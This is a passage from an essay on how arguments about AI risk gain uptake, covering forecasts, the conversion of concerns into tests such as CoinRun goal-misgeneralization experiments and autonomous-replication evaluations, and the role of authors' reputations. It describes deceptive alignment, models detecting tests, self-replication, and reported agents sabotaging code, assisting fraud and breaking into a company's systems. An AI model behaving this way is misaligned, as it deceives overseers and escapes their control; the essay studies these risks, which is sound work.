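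These results suggest that an author with a wide range of estimates should print the range instead of adding a vague warning. But statisticians can measure unemployment, and readers may be less forgiving about a forecast of something that has never happened. The ranges were also narrow compared with Carlsmith's, whose highest estimate is forty times his lowest. And all of these studies measured people's survey answers, not what they did afterwards.

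### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

An easily quoted number is a problem if it has no basis, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this is true of AI risk estimates. They object to governments relying on such forecasts, because governments need to justify costly decisions to people who disagree and can't do that with a number nobody can explain. They don't mind academics or companies making the forecasts. They consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

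Inductive estimates rely on past cases, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that everyone is unsure whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that none of these cases contains any information about either question.

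A deductive estimate comes from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency varies with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a capable machine needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier, and even if correct, it would only help predict when capable AI will arrive, not whether it would turn against people.

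That leaves subjective probabilities, or informed guesses. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

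Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle whose estimates of very rare events to trust, because too many forecasts would be needed. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always knows and states the true probability. A second also knows it but never goes below 1%, and so badly exaggerates very rare events. If the two forecast different sets of events, telling them apart with 95% reliability would take around a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Those figures depend partly on the set-up. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation with the first rule gives something like a hundred thousand, which is still far more than anyone will ever collect about disasters.

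They also suggest a social reason why estimates might be too high. People in AI safety call their personal estimate their "p(doom)", and Narayanan and Kapoor think that having a high one has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They present this as an impression, not a finding. Carlsmith similarly says that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it.

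The label "p(doom)" also hides which event each number refers to. Carlsmith's 5% is for permanent disempowerment by power-seeking AI before 2070, the tournament's 3% is for extinction by 2100, and Ord's one in ten is for existential catastrophe over a century. Listed together as "p(doom)", these figures look like a disagreement about one event, though they are partly estimates of different events.

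Forecasters have answers to much of this. Anyone who calls the risk negligible, or claims that restricting AI would make it worse, is also making a forecast, but one too vague to check. Forecasts of apparently unique events can also be useful. On 15 December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. This rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still printing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. On this view, changes in an estimate are often more useful than its level, because they show which events should worry people. Although forecasts of extinction can't be scored, people can check who has been right about AI progress over the last few years.

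The Ukraine example is weaker than it looks, because there are many past invasions to compare it with and the question was settled in about ten weeks. The point about track records is stronger, but it addresses only part of the problem. A forecaster who keeps predicting AI capabilities correctly has earned some trust on Carlsmith's first premise but hardly any on his third, which is about the goals AI systems will have.

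Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that nobody can defend an estimate of 5% over one of 2%, and a law that depended on the difference would be hard to justify. That doesn't mean governments can ignore the risk, because a government that rejects the estimates still has to decide what to do, and doing nothing also assumes something about how large the danger is.

### Eighteen risks at 10% or more

If high probabilities of harm from credible people were enough to produce action, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) should have produced a great deal of it. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each one they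 knew something about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030.

On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as they were. AI systems with dangerous capabilities received the highest estimate, 21.5%. Even assuming companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

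These figures are less alarming than they sound, because "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, which is above that damage threshold. Saeri and colleagues note that tournaments with a much stricter definition, 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They used 10% only as a convenient reference level, and they didn't ask how likely it was that at least one of the catastrophes would happen. The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general. Some members had put themselves forward, and of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey.

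Press coverage is the easiest response to document. TechTarget, a trade publication, reported that the survey "puts hard numbers behind a warning" that researchers had been giving for years. Since the numbers were the new part, this is good evidence that numbers attract attention, though it is only one article. The study came out in June 2026, and governments have had just a few months to react, so a lack of official action so far would prove little.

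The same coverage offers a better test of whether probabilities drive decisions. According to TechTarget, US policy on advanced AI changed because of a cybersecurity scare, after reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. The Trump administration then issued an executive order on giving the government voluntary early access to advanced models. TechTarget reports far less urgency about concentration of power. Yet the experts gave the two dangers similar chances of ending in catastrophe, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for power centralisation, with wide and overlapping margins of error. If probability determined what governments act on, the two should have received similar treatment. TechTarget attributes the difference to security threats fitting existing government frameworks and being easier to assign to someone.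 That is a journalist's reading of recent policy, but the contrast is hard to explain with the probabilities alone.

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, which would probably trigger mandatory precautions. A probability may change a decision mainly when somebody has agreed beforehand what will happen if it is too high. AI has few such rules. The frontier labs' safety frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do, so a lab that accepted the panel's 21.5% would still have trouble deciding which safeguard to adopt in response. The survey had no question about which precautions would work, so it couldn't help the lab choose either.

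## Whether turning an argument into a test helps

A test gives a lab something to do about a risk, which an estimate such as a 21.5% chance of catastrophe doesn't, even if the lab accepts it. For example, somebody might turn the argument that a model could help an amateur make a weapon into a set of scored tasks. Researchers can then publish scores and debate the method, and a company can promise tighter security for any model that scores above a certain level. An official who could never defend a philosopher's intuition to a sceptical minister can cite a result. The best reason to expect a test to help an analysis spread is that none of these people has to accept the whole argument first. Rogers's theory also predicts that a test will help, because one team can try it on one model and other people can see what happened.

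### From a concept to a required response

Fully turning an argument into a test takes six steps. The steps below use a toy example from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The first three come from the paper, and the last three are invented to complete the example.

1. **Concept:** training may leave a program with a goal that differs from the one its designers rewarded.
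2. **Observable sign:** in a new setting, the program is still competent but heads for the wrong thing.
3. **Test environment:** in training, the program earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door is red. In the test, the doors are blue and some other objects are red.
4. **Score:** the share of test mazes in which the program goes to a red object.
5. **Threshold:** 5%.
6. **Required response:** if the score is above 5%, the company retrains the program before anyone uses it.

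In training, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every maze, so rewards can't be used to tell them apart. The difference shows up only when the doors change colour.

Conversions seem to fail most often at the second step and the last two. The sign chosen at the second step may be a poor substitute for the concept, since a program could go to red objects without having anything that deserves to be called a goal. The wording at the fifth step may be so loose that two people who see the same score disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold. Many conversions never reach the fifth step, because a researcher can publish a score but has no authority to make a company respond to it. The sixth step requires someone willing to lose time or money when the result is bad.

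### A coin in the wrong place

Hubinger and colleagues argued that training a neural network, which is itself a search, could produce an optimiser with a different objective. This is a more specific worry than a program going to the wrong object, because they defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible plans or actions for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Their analogy for training was evolution, which selects for passing on genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. They were particularly worried about deceptive alignment, in which the network works out what its trainers want and goes along with it only until they can no longer modify it. They called their analysis of how this would develop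 speculative.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* appeared in June 2019, and proposals for experiments soon followed. Hubinger listed several in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* and suggested that a clear demonstration could help make the case that the problem was real. Matthew Barnett proposed a maze in which a program needs keys to open chests.

The best-known test came two years later and used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The program still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When they put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the program did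 much better at pursuing it.

In another version of the experiment, the character could pass through the wall at the end. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the program that estimates how promising a situation is gave its highest rating to standing at the wall. Two parts of one program had apparently learned different goals, which would have been difficult to discover by argument alone.

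In a later version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues gave the failure a formal definition with two conditions. The program earns little reward in the new setting, and its behaviour is more probable if an agent is pursuing a goal than if a device is following a fixed rule. In a small grid world, they could check the second condition by calculation. The probability that the behaviour came from an agent was 99.99% for a program that walked to the goal's old position and about 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complicated settings, so for CoinRun they had to rely on experiments like the one with the wall.

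The link between the 2019 argument and this test is unusually well documented. Langosco and colleagues write that the argument motivated their choice of topic. One of their mazes uses an idea from Hubinger, another comes from Barnett, and they thank Hubinger for his guidance. Better AI models do little to explain why the test was done, since the training method dated from 2017 and the collection of games from 2019. Researchers who study how programs perform in unfamiliar settings might have moved the coin eventually, since they already knew that neural networks rely on shortcuts. But Langosco and colleagues knew of no earlier academic work that focused on this failure, so the 2019 paper probably made the experiment happen sooner.

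Personal contacts may have mattered as much as the paper. Rohin Shah gave feedback on the 2019 paper before it came out, then advised Langosco and colleagues and suggested the term "goal misgeneralization". At DeepMind, he was joint first author of a follow-up paper. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found the same kind of failure in other systems. In one experiment, the researchers gave the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknown values. In each example, the model's replies included questions about the values before the answer. When the researchers then asked Gopher to add 6 and 2, it first output a question about what 6 was. Haas's theory of expert networks predicts this sequence of studies about as well as testability does.

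All of this uptake was in research. A score on CoinRun doesn't help a company decide whether to release a chatbot, and neither study set a threshold that would oblige anyone to act.

### Recognising a test

In July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagines a company called Magma that trains a very capable model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks and rewards it for behaviour that people approve of. Magma takes only the obvious precautions. When staff notice bad behaviour, they set up more situations where it could occur, penalise it, and check on fresh examples that it has stopped. Cotra expects Alex to eventually pass every safety test Magma can set. She also expects it to understand its own training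 very well, including the psychology of the people who reward it. This would give it an incentive to look safe for as long as they control it.

Cotra calls this understanding situational awareness. (Aschenbrenner later used the same phrase as a title, but he meant people who grasp how fast AI is advancing.) She describes it as a cluster of skills that a model can have to varying degrees. A model with these skills can make predictions about itself as distinct from the rest of the world, understands what shaped it and who has power over it, and knows how its actions affect other people.

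A cluster of skills is easier to test than a single mysterious property, because each skill can have its own questions. A tester can ask a model what kind of system it is, what its answers could affect, or whether the current conversation is a test. Researchers have since used questions like these to build a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. They now also study separately whether models can tell they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and reports on new models in 2025 and 2026 gave figures for it.

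Figures for how often models recognize tests are easy to misread. One method is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, but this misses cases where the model notices and doesn't write it down. Another is to show the model a mixture of tests and real conversations and ask which are which. If it correctly identifies 80 out of 100 tests but also calls 70 out of 100 real conversations tests, the high score mostly reflects a tendency to call any conversation a test.

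Neither method shows whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. To find out, experimenters have to compare its behaviour on tests it recognises and tests it doesn't, but these tests may also differ in other ways, such as how realistic they are. It is also unclear what a threshold would require, because a high score only means that the model's good results on other tests are weaker evidence that it is safe, not that it is dangerous.

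Cotra's influence on these tests is harder to establish than Hubinger's on CoinRun. Three years before her, Hubinger and colleagues had argued that a deceptive system would look for signs of whether it was still in training. Testers also had a practical reason to study the subject, because a model that behaves differently in tests makes all their other results less reliable. Once models could write that a scenario looked artificial, somebody would have wanted to count how often they did. Researchers would therefore probably have developed these tests without Cotra's essay, though it may have supplied a convenient definition and persuaded some of them to start earlier.

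Money is another possible cause. Cotra announced that her team at Open Philanthropy was inviting proposals for benchmarks of how well AI agents handle difficult real-world tasks, modeled on work by ARC Evals, a testing group that has since become METR. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the CoinRun experiments. When an argument comes from someone at a foundation that pays for tests, it's hard to tell whether researchers are responding to the argument or to the grants.

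### Copying itself

Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running there without human help. The worry follows from the argument about power-seeking, because a system with copies in many places would be hard to switch off. Autonomous replication is much easier to test than deceptive alignment, because testers can break it down into ordinary tasks, such as obtaining and paying for computing power and setting up software, and see how many a model can do.

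Safety frameworks attached thresholds to capabilities of this kind. In the early frameworks, companies also promised to hold back further development and release if a model crossed a threshold and the safeguards looked insufficient (Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. All three covered autonomous capabilities as well as misuse. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which risks would be unacceptable, and 17 Chinese developers later made similar voluntary commitments.

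A capability threshold is a more demanding written commitment than the promise about racing in OpenAI's charter, because outsiders can in principle check whether a model has crossed it, though in practice they often can't. Pistillo gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a phrase in OpenAI's framework that reasonable observers could interpret differently. When he wrote, Anthropic was still defining its highest thresholds. The British government had recommended thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Pistillo proposes splitting each dangerous capability into the simpler skills that a model would need first, and having standards bodies agree on the list.

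Tests of replication already turn an argument into a test in roughly this way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has reported that models' success rate on component tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025. An official can easily cite this result, but it's much harder to say how much danger it indicates.

Suppose that replicating in the real world takes five steps and that a model has an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each. It would complete all five about 8% of the time, or about 42% if it could try each step twice. Real defences may be stronger than those in the test, and a failed attempt might alert somebody. The tests also measure whether models can do these tasks when asked, not whether they would try without being asked. An official needs the threat model as well as the number, because people copy software all the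 time and a program that can copy itself may not sound alarming.

Many of the component tasks would probably exist even if nobody had worried about replication, because companies that want to sell agents for long computer jobs need to know whether those agents can set up servers and manage accounts. But probably nobody would have combined the tasks into a replication score, or set a threshold for it, without an argument that replication was dangerous. That argument circulated in many documents and conversations, and no single text clearly deserves the credit.

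An argument that can be tested isn't always taken up further than one that can't. A particular document's influence is clearest in the CoinRun case, but the uptake stayed within research. Replication was included in written commitments, but nobody can say which document was responsible. OpenAI's promise about racing became a written commitment in 2018 without any test, so a test isn't always necessary.

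### Whether the test replaces the worry

The main objection to turning an argument into a test is that this can replace the original worry with an easier one. People then mistake progress on the test for progress on the original worry.

Work after 2019 suggests that making an argument testable can remove part of it. For Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested behaviour, and said that their work doesn't demonstrate or address the learned optimisers described in the 2019 paper. Shah and colleagues defined the failure without requiring the model to have any internal representation of a goal. These changes made the idea easier to test but left out much of what had made it frightening.

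*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper subtitled *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, describes two programs. The first, an ordinary program, got the moved coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline that got it 55.5% of the time. The second kept learning on the changed levels without any information about rewards, and it went back for the coin in a situation where the ordinary program got stuck. This is a useful result about a video game, but someone who knew the 2019 argument only through CoinRun might conclude that the problem was nearly solved, or that designers just need to vary 2% of the training levels. Varying them works if designers know what to vary, and in a more complicated setting they may not. Hubinger and colleagues also thought that a deceptive goal could survive training on a wide variety of tasks.

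Deceptive alignment is especially hard to turn into a test, because a deceptive system such as Cotra's Alex would get the same perfect score as a safe model. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that methods for inspecting a network's internals could help, but these are much harder to develop than a new set of game levels.

Testing also favours worries about a single model, because a tester can easily put a model in a test environment. An economy or an electorate is much harder to test this way, and attempts to measure people's loss of influence over them are at an early stage.

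Defenders of testing reply that researchers can improve an imperfect measure, and that people drop a worry nobody measures. The first claim has decent support. For example, the CoinRun definition could count a program as having the wrong goal when it only lacked the ability to pursue the right one. Shah and colleagues corrected this in their 2022 paper by requiring that the program be capable of what its designers intended.

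Test results have also improved the conceptual work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the distinction between incompetence and a wrong goal to show that a standard remedy could backfire. Helping a system predict its surroundings better should reduce failures from incompetence, but it would also help a system with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively. A later revision added experimental findings up to early 2025.

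By 2026, researchers were testing frontier models for misaligned behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. These are case studies, so they show that such behaviour can happen but not how common it is. One co-author, Robert Kirk of the UK AI Security Institute, had commented on drafts of the CoinRun paper, but this doesn't prove that one line of research led to the other.

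The evidence for the second half of the reply is mixed. Deceptive alignment had no good test in 2019, but safety researchers didn't drop it, and Cotra's essay three years later is about much the same danger. Companies were slower to take it up. Pistillo points out that OpenAI's framework of December 2023 didn't cover scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, although tests of the company's later models drew attention to it. He works at Apollo Research, which runs such tests, so he has an interest in people taking them seriously. Still, four and a half years of argument had not got the danger into that document. This is only one case, but a policy built around capability levels has no obvious place for a danger nobody knows how to measure.

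## Whether it matters who the author is

When nobody can test for a danger, a reader can either check the reasoning or decide whether to trust the author. Checking takes far longer than looking up where the author works. Someone evaluating Carlsmith's six premises needs to know about machine learning, corporate incentives and how governments respond to disasters, and after a week's reading they may still not know whether 40% is a reasonable figure for the third premise.

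Judging a warning by its source is often sensible. An official who receives a hundred warnings a year and has time to read ten should probably pick the ones whose authors have been right before, know the technology first-hand, or would lose something by exaggerating. The official will miss some good warnings from strangers, but would miss more by picking at random. If readers work this way, the same text should do well under one name and badly under another. The name should matter even more for a speculative analysis than for an ordinary scientific paper, because the paper at least contains data that a sceptic can examine.

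### One manuscript, two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an author's name affects how reviewers judge a paper, using a real finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42. A finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. Each reviewer saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The cleanest comparison is among the 313 reviewers who agreed to review the paper before they saw any name.

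| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Smith's name helped more than Inoua's hurt, but both effects were large. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks on all six of the journal's standard questions, such as whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate, even though they had the data and figures in front of them. They couldn't have been trying to please him, because the authors never learned who the reviewers were. Huber and colleagues think the reviewers assumed that a paper by Smith would be good.

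The name made less difference to whether people agreed to review the paper. Among those who answered the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, 28.5% when it named Inoua and 30.7% when it named nobody. People who knew the paper was Inoua's when they accepted also reviewed it less harshly than those who found out afterwards, and among them his disadvantage compared with an anonymous author was not statistically significant. An unknown writer whose readers choose what to read, as blog readers do, may therefore suffer less than the 65% suggests.

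This is strong evidence that a name can change experts' verdicts, but it comes from one paper in one field, and few authors are as eminent as a Nobel laureate. The evidence from a field closer to AI is weaker. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and reports that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers where reviewers could see who the authors were, though those conferences may also differ in other ways. A reviewer loses nothing by making a recommendation to a journal, whereas a company that acts on a warning may have to delay a product.

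### What machine learning researchers liked

The nearest equivalent for AI risk is a small 2022 pilot study. Vael Gates and Collin Burns picked authors at random from three leading machine learning conferences and asked them to read or watch eight fairly short introductions to AI safety. About 28 researchers rated each one on seven-point scales for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table gives the overall order of preference.

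| Place | Author | Author's background | What participants read or watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Machine learning professor | Blog posts on how AI changes in kind as it grows |
| 2= | Vael Gates | Social scientist | Talk on interviews with AI researchers |
| 2= | Sam Bowman | Language-technology professor | Essay asking colleagues to engage with AI safety |
| 4= | John Schulman | OpenAI co-founder | Post on common arguments about alignment |
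| 4= | Stuart Russell | Author of a leading AI textbook | Short essay on the risk from capable AI |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher, then at OpenAI | Talk on current alignment work |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Foundation researcher | Essay on why alignment could be hard |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Foundation researcher, trained in philosophy | Talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI |

Participants liked Carlsmith's talk least and found it least informative. Cotra's essay, which was earlier and gentler than her story about Alex and Magma, did only slightly better overall. People already worried about AI tended to think highly of both. In their comments, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or extinction, and they wanted realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation.

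Credentials may not explain why Cotra and Carlsmith did worse than Steinhardt. Carlsmith's talk might have come last even if a machine learning professor had given it. Cotra and Carlsmith also wrote more philosophically than Steinhardt and argued for a more alarming conclusion. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, so agreeing with them commits the reader to much less.

Two results don't fit the credentials explanation well. Gates is not an AI researcher but tied for second place, although the participants knew that Gates was running the survey, and the talk was about people like them. Christiano had co-written influential machine learning papers and came sixth. The participants also all went through the material in the same order, so earlier pieces may have affected the ratings of later ones. Nobody asked them how far each piece had changed their minds, and someone could enjoy Steinhardt's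 posts without thinking or acting any differently afterward.

An author-swap study could separate these causes, but nobody seems to have done one. Researchers would take one essay and tell some readers that a machine learning professor wrote it, tell others that a foundation analyst did, and tell the rest nothing about the author. They would repeat this with a second version that made the same claims in a more technical style. They could then measure the effects of the name and the style separately by comparing groups that differed in only one of them. To avoid lying to readers, they could use a new essay that a famous researcher and an unknown one had written together, as Huber and colleagues did. A rough calculation suggests that detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 readers in each of the six groups, or nearly 400 altogether.

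Such a study should also follow up with the readers months later, as Gates did after interviewing 97 AI researchers about the same subject in early 2022. Five or six months after the interviews, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are self-reports without a comparison group, but they suggest that someone without a reputation in machine learning can influence researchers in the field, given enough time to answer their objections.

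Many researchers had not encountered the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the argument that nearly any goal gives an AI system a reason to seek power. The figure for scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, was 58%. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

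Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the evidence is weak. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field also attended.

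The survey also included a small experiment. Field randomly gave each participant one of four passages: Russell's essay, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Participants found Russell's essay the most convincing, as the credentials explanation predicts. But the differences weren't statistically significant, only 87 people reached the final part, and the passages again differed in text as well as author.

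### Famous readers and famous signatures

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the usual example of an analysis that succeeded because important people recommended it. The book argues that a machine much more intelligent than people could be impossible to control. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, weeks after it came out, and Bill Gates and Sam Altman praised it the following year. In January 2015, Musk pledged $10 million for research on AI safety. That December, he and Altman were among the founders of OpenAI.

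Musk and Altman could act on *Superintelligence* in ways ordinary readers couldn't, so their attention mattered a great deal. It is less clear that the book changed their minds. Musk had told a television interviewer in June 2014, before it was published, that he thought AI might be dangerous. He may have recommended the book because he already agreed with it, which would make its influence partly symbolic in Weiss's sense.

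Bostrom's position as an Oxford professor probably helped too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no university degree, had been making largely the same argument online for over a decade, mostly to a small group of enthusiasts. When Bostrom made it in a book from Oxford University Press, it reached people who had never heard of Yudkowsky. The contrast is a little like the experiment with Smith and Inoua, but the texts weren't identical. Bostrom's book was more systematic, and it also appeared when AI was visibly improving.

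The recommendations did less to spread the book's ideas among researchers. Bostrom devotes much of a chapter to instrumental convergence, but a decade later most of Field's respondents barely recognised the term. Some may have known the idea but not the name, since 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives such as self-preservation. Even so, a billionaire's endorsement seems to have brought the book money and fame much faster than it brought careful readers.

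In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no argument, so it relied almost completely on who signed it. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That September, von der Leyen read the statement out in the European Parliament, which she probably would not have done if it had been unsigned.

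The statement is therefore good evidence that signatures can draw senior officials' attention to an idea, but much weaker evidence that they change decisions. ChatGPT had been out for six months by then, and politicians were already looking for something to say about AI. Signing also didn't commit the companies to anything. The signatures even gave critics a reason to suspect the motives of people who were advertising the dangers of the technology they were building.

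### An insider resigns

Jacob Coxon's resignation dealt with that suspicion better than the statement did. On 8 September 2026, he announced on X that he had left Anthropic, and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* the next day that Coxon had given up his equity in Anthropic by leaving. He had been there for four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and employees had to stay for six before any stock vested. Someone exaggerating to raise a company's value doesn't usually leave two months before he would own part of it. Giving up the equity makes it more likely that Coxon was sincere, but it isn't evidence that he was right about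 superintelligence.

The thread had 169 million views within five days, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* notes that the thread's main claim was not new and attributes the difference to Coxon's position inside a leading lab. He had no secret evidence of catastrophe, and he said he had not seen Anthropic sacrifice safety to beat a competitor. But unlike outsiders who analyse the dangers of AI, he could report first-hand how people inside a lab talked to each other, including phrases such as "crunch time".

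Some of those colleagues then publicly supported him. Hubinger, whose 2019 paper had introduced many researchers to deceptive alignment, was by then Anthropic's alignment science lead. In a reply quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%, but added that current models were not an extinction threat. That short reply probably reached far more people than the paper, which contains the actual argument.

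Insider status can't be the whole explanation, because other insiders had already resigned with warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning letter seven months before Coxon, as Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026) reports. Paddo puts the thread's views at 28 times those of Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, which implies about six million for Leike. Seniority doesn't explain this gap, since Leike had been joint head of the OpenAI team responsible for controlling superintelligent AI, while Coxon was a 27-year-old who worked on training models.

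Coxon had other advantages. He used blunter language, he had given up money, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. View counts are also a poor measure of how many people read a post, because X counts a view whenever the post appears on someone's screen. Even so, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that an author's rank matters most.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but Paddo describes what Amodei then published as a plan to keep building. Readers outside the company may have needed Coxon's word that the people inside it were afraid. Amodei had signed the 2023 statement and already knew this, and doubt about the source was never his reason for objecting to stopping.

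### When a reputation hurts

An author's identity can also count against an analysis, and some authors soften what they write because they expect this. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers choose careful language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. The comments in Gates and Burns's pilot suggest that their caution is reasonable, because a researcher who depends on the respect of machine learning colleagues has good reason not to sound like the talk that came last.

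Experienced policy people in Washington have often advised newcomers to avoid explicit AGI scenarios and discuss familiar dangers such as cyberattacks instead. They worry that an official who finds one claim ridiculous will stop listening to the same person about everything else. The advice may be good for an individual's career, but it makes the effect of the arguments harder to judge, since a senator's silence about loss of control doesn't show that the argument failed if staff never made it. Vance's interest in *AI 2027*, a very explicit scenario, suggests that the advice is sometimes too cautious, though he is only one reader.

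Affiliation with effective altruism was a further problem. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many decided that this meant working on AI risk. The movement's reputation suffered badly in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange run by one of its biggest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra and Carlsmith had written their analyses, was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows were steering lawmakers towards speculative dangers and rules that would suit the largest companies.

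The same job could help an author with some readers and hurt them with others. Within effective altruism, readers presumed that a long report from Open Philanthropy was competent. A hostile congressional aide might see the same name and suspect a lobbying campaign. Cash and colleagues would call this a loss of legitimacy, which a better argument wouldn't repair.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. Nobody has measured how many analyses authors softened, delayed or never wrote because they feared for their reputations, and no list of cases can include the unwritten ones. The fear may also be fading, at least inside the labs. Hubinger gave his estimate under his own name while working for Anthropic, and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also supported Coxon publicly, as LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports.

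### Leo Szilard and the bomb

Standing and access are not enough. The physicist Leo Szilard had both, but he had far less success than they should have brought him. He had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and by 1939 he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He wrote a letter to President Roosevelt, got Albert Einstein to sign it because few names carried more weight, and had a friend of Roosevelt's deliver it.

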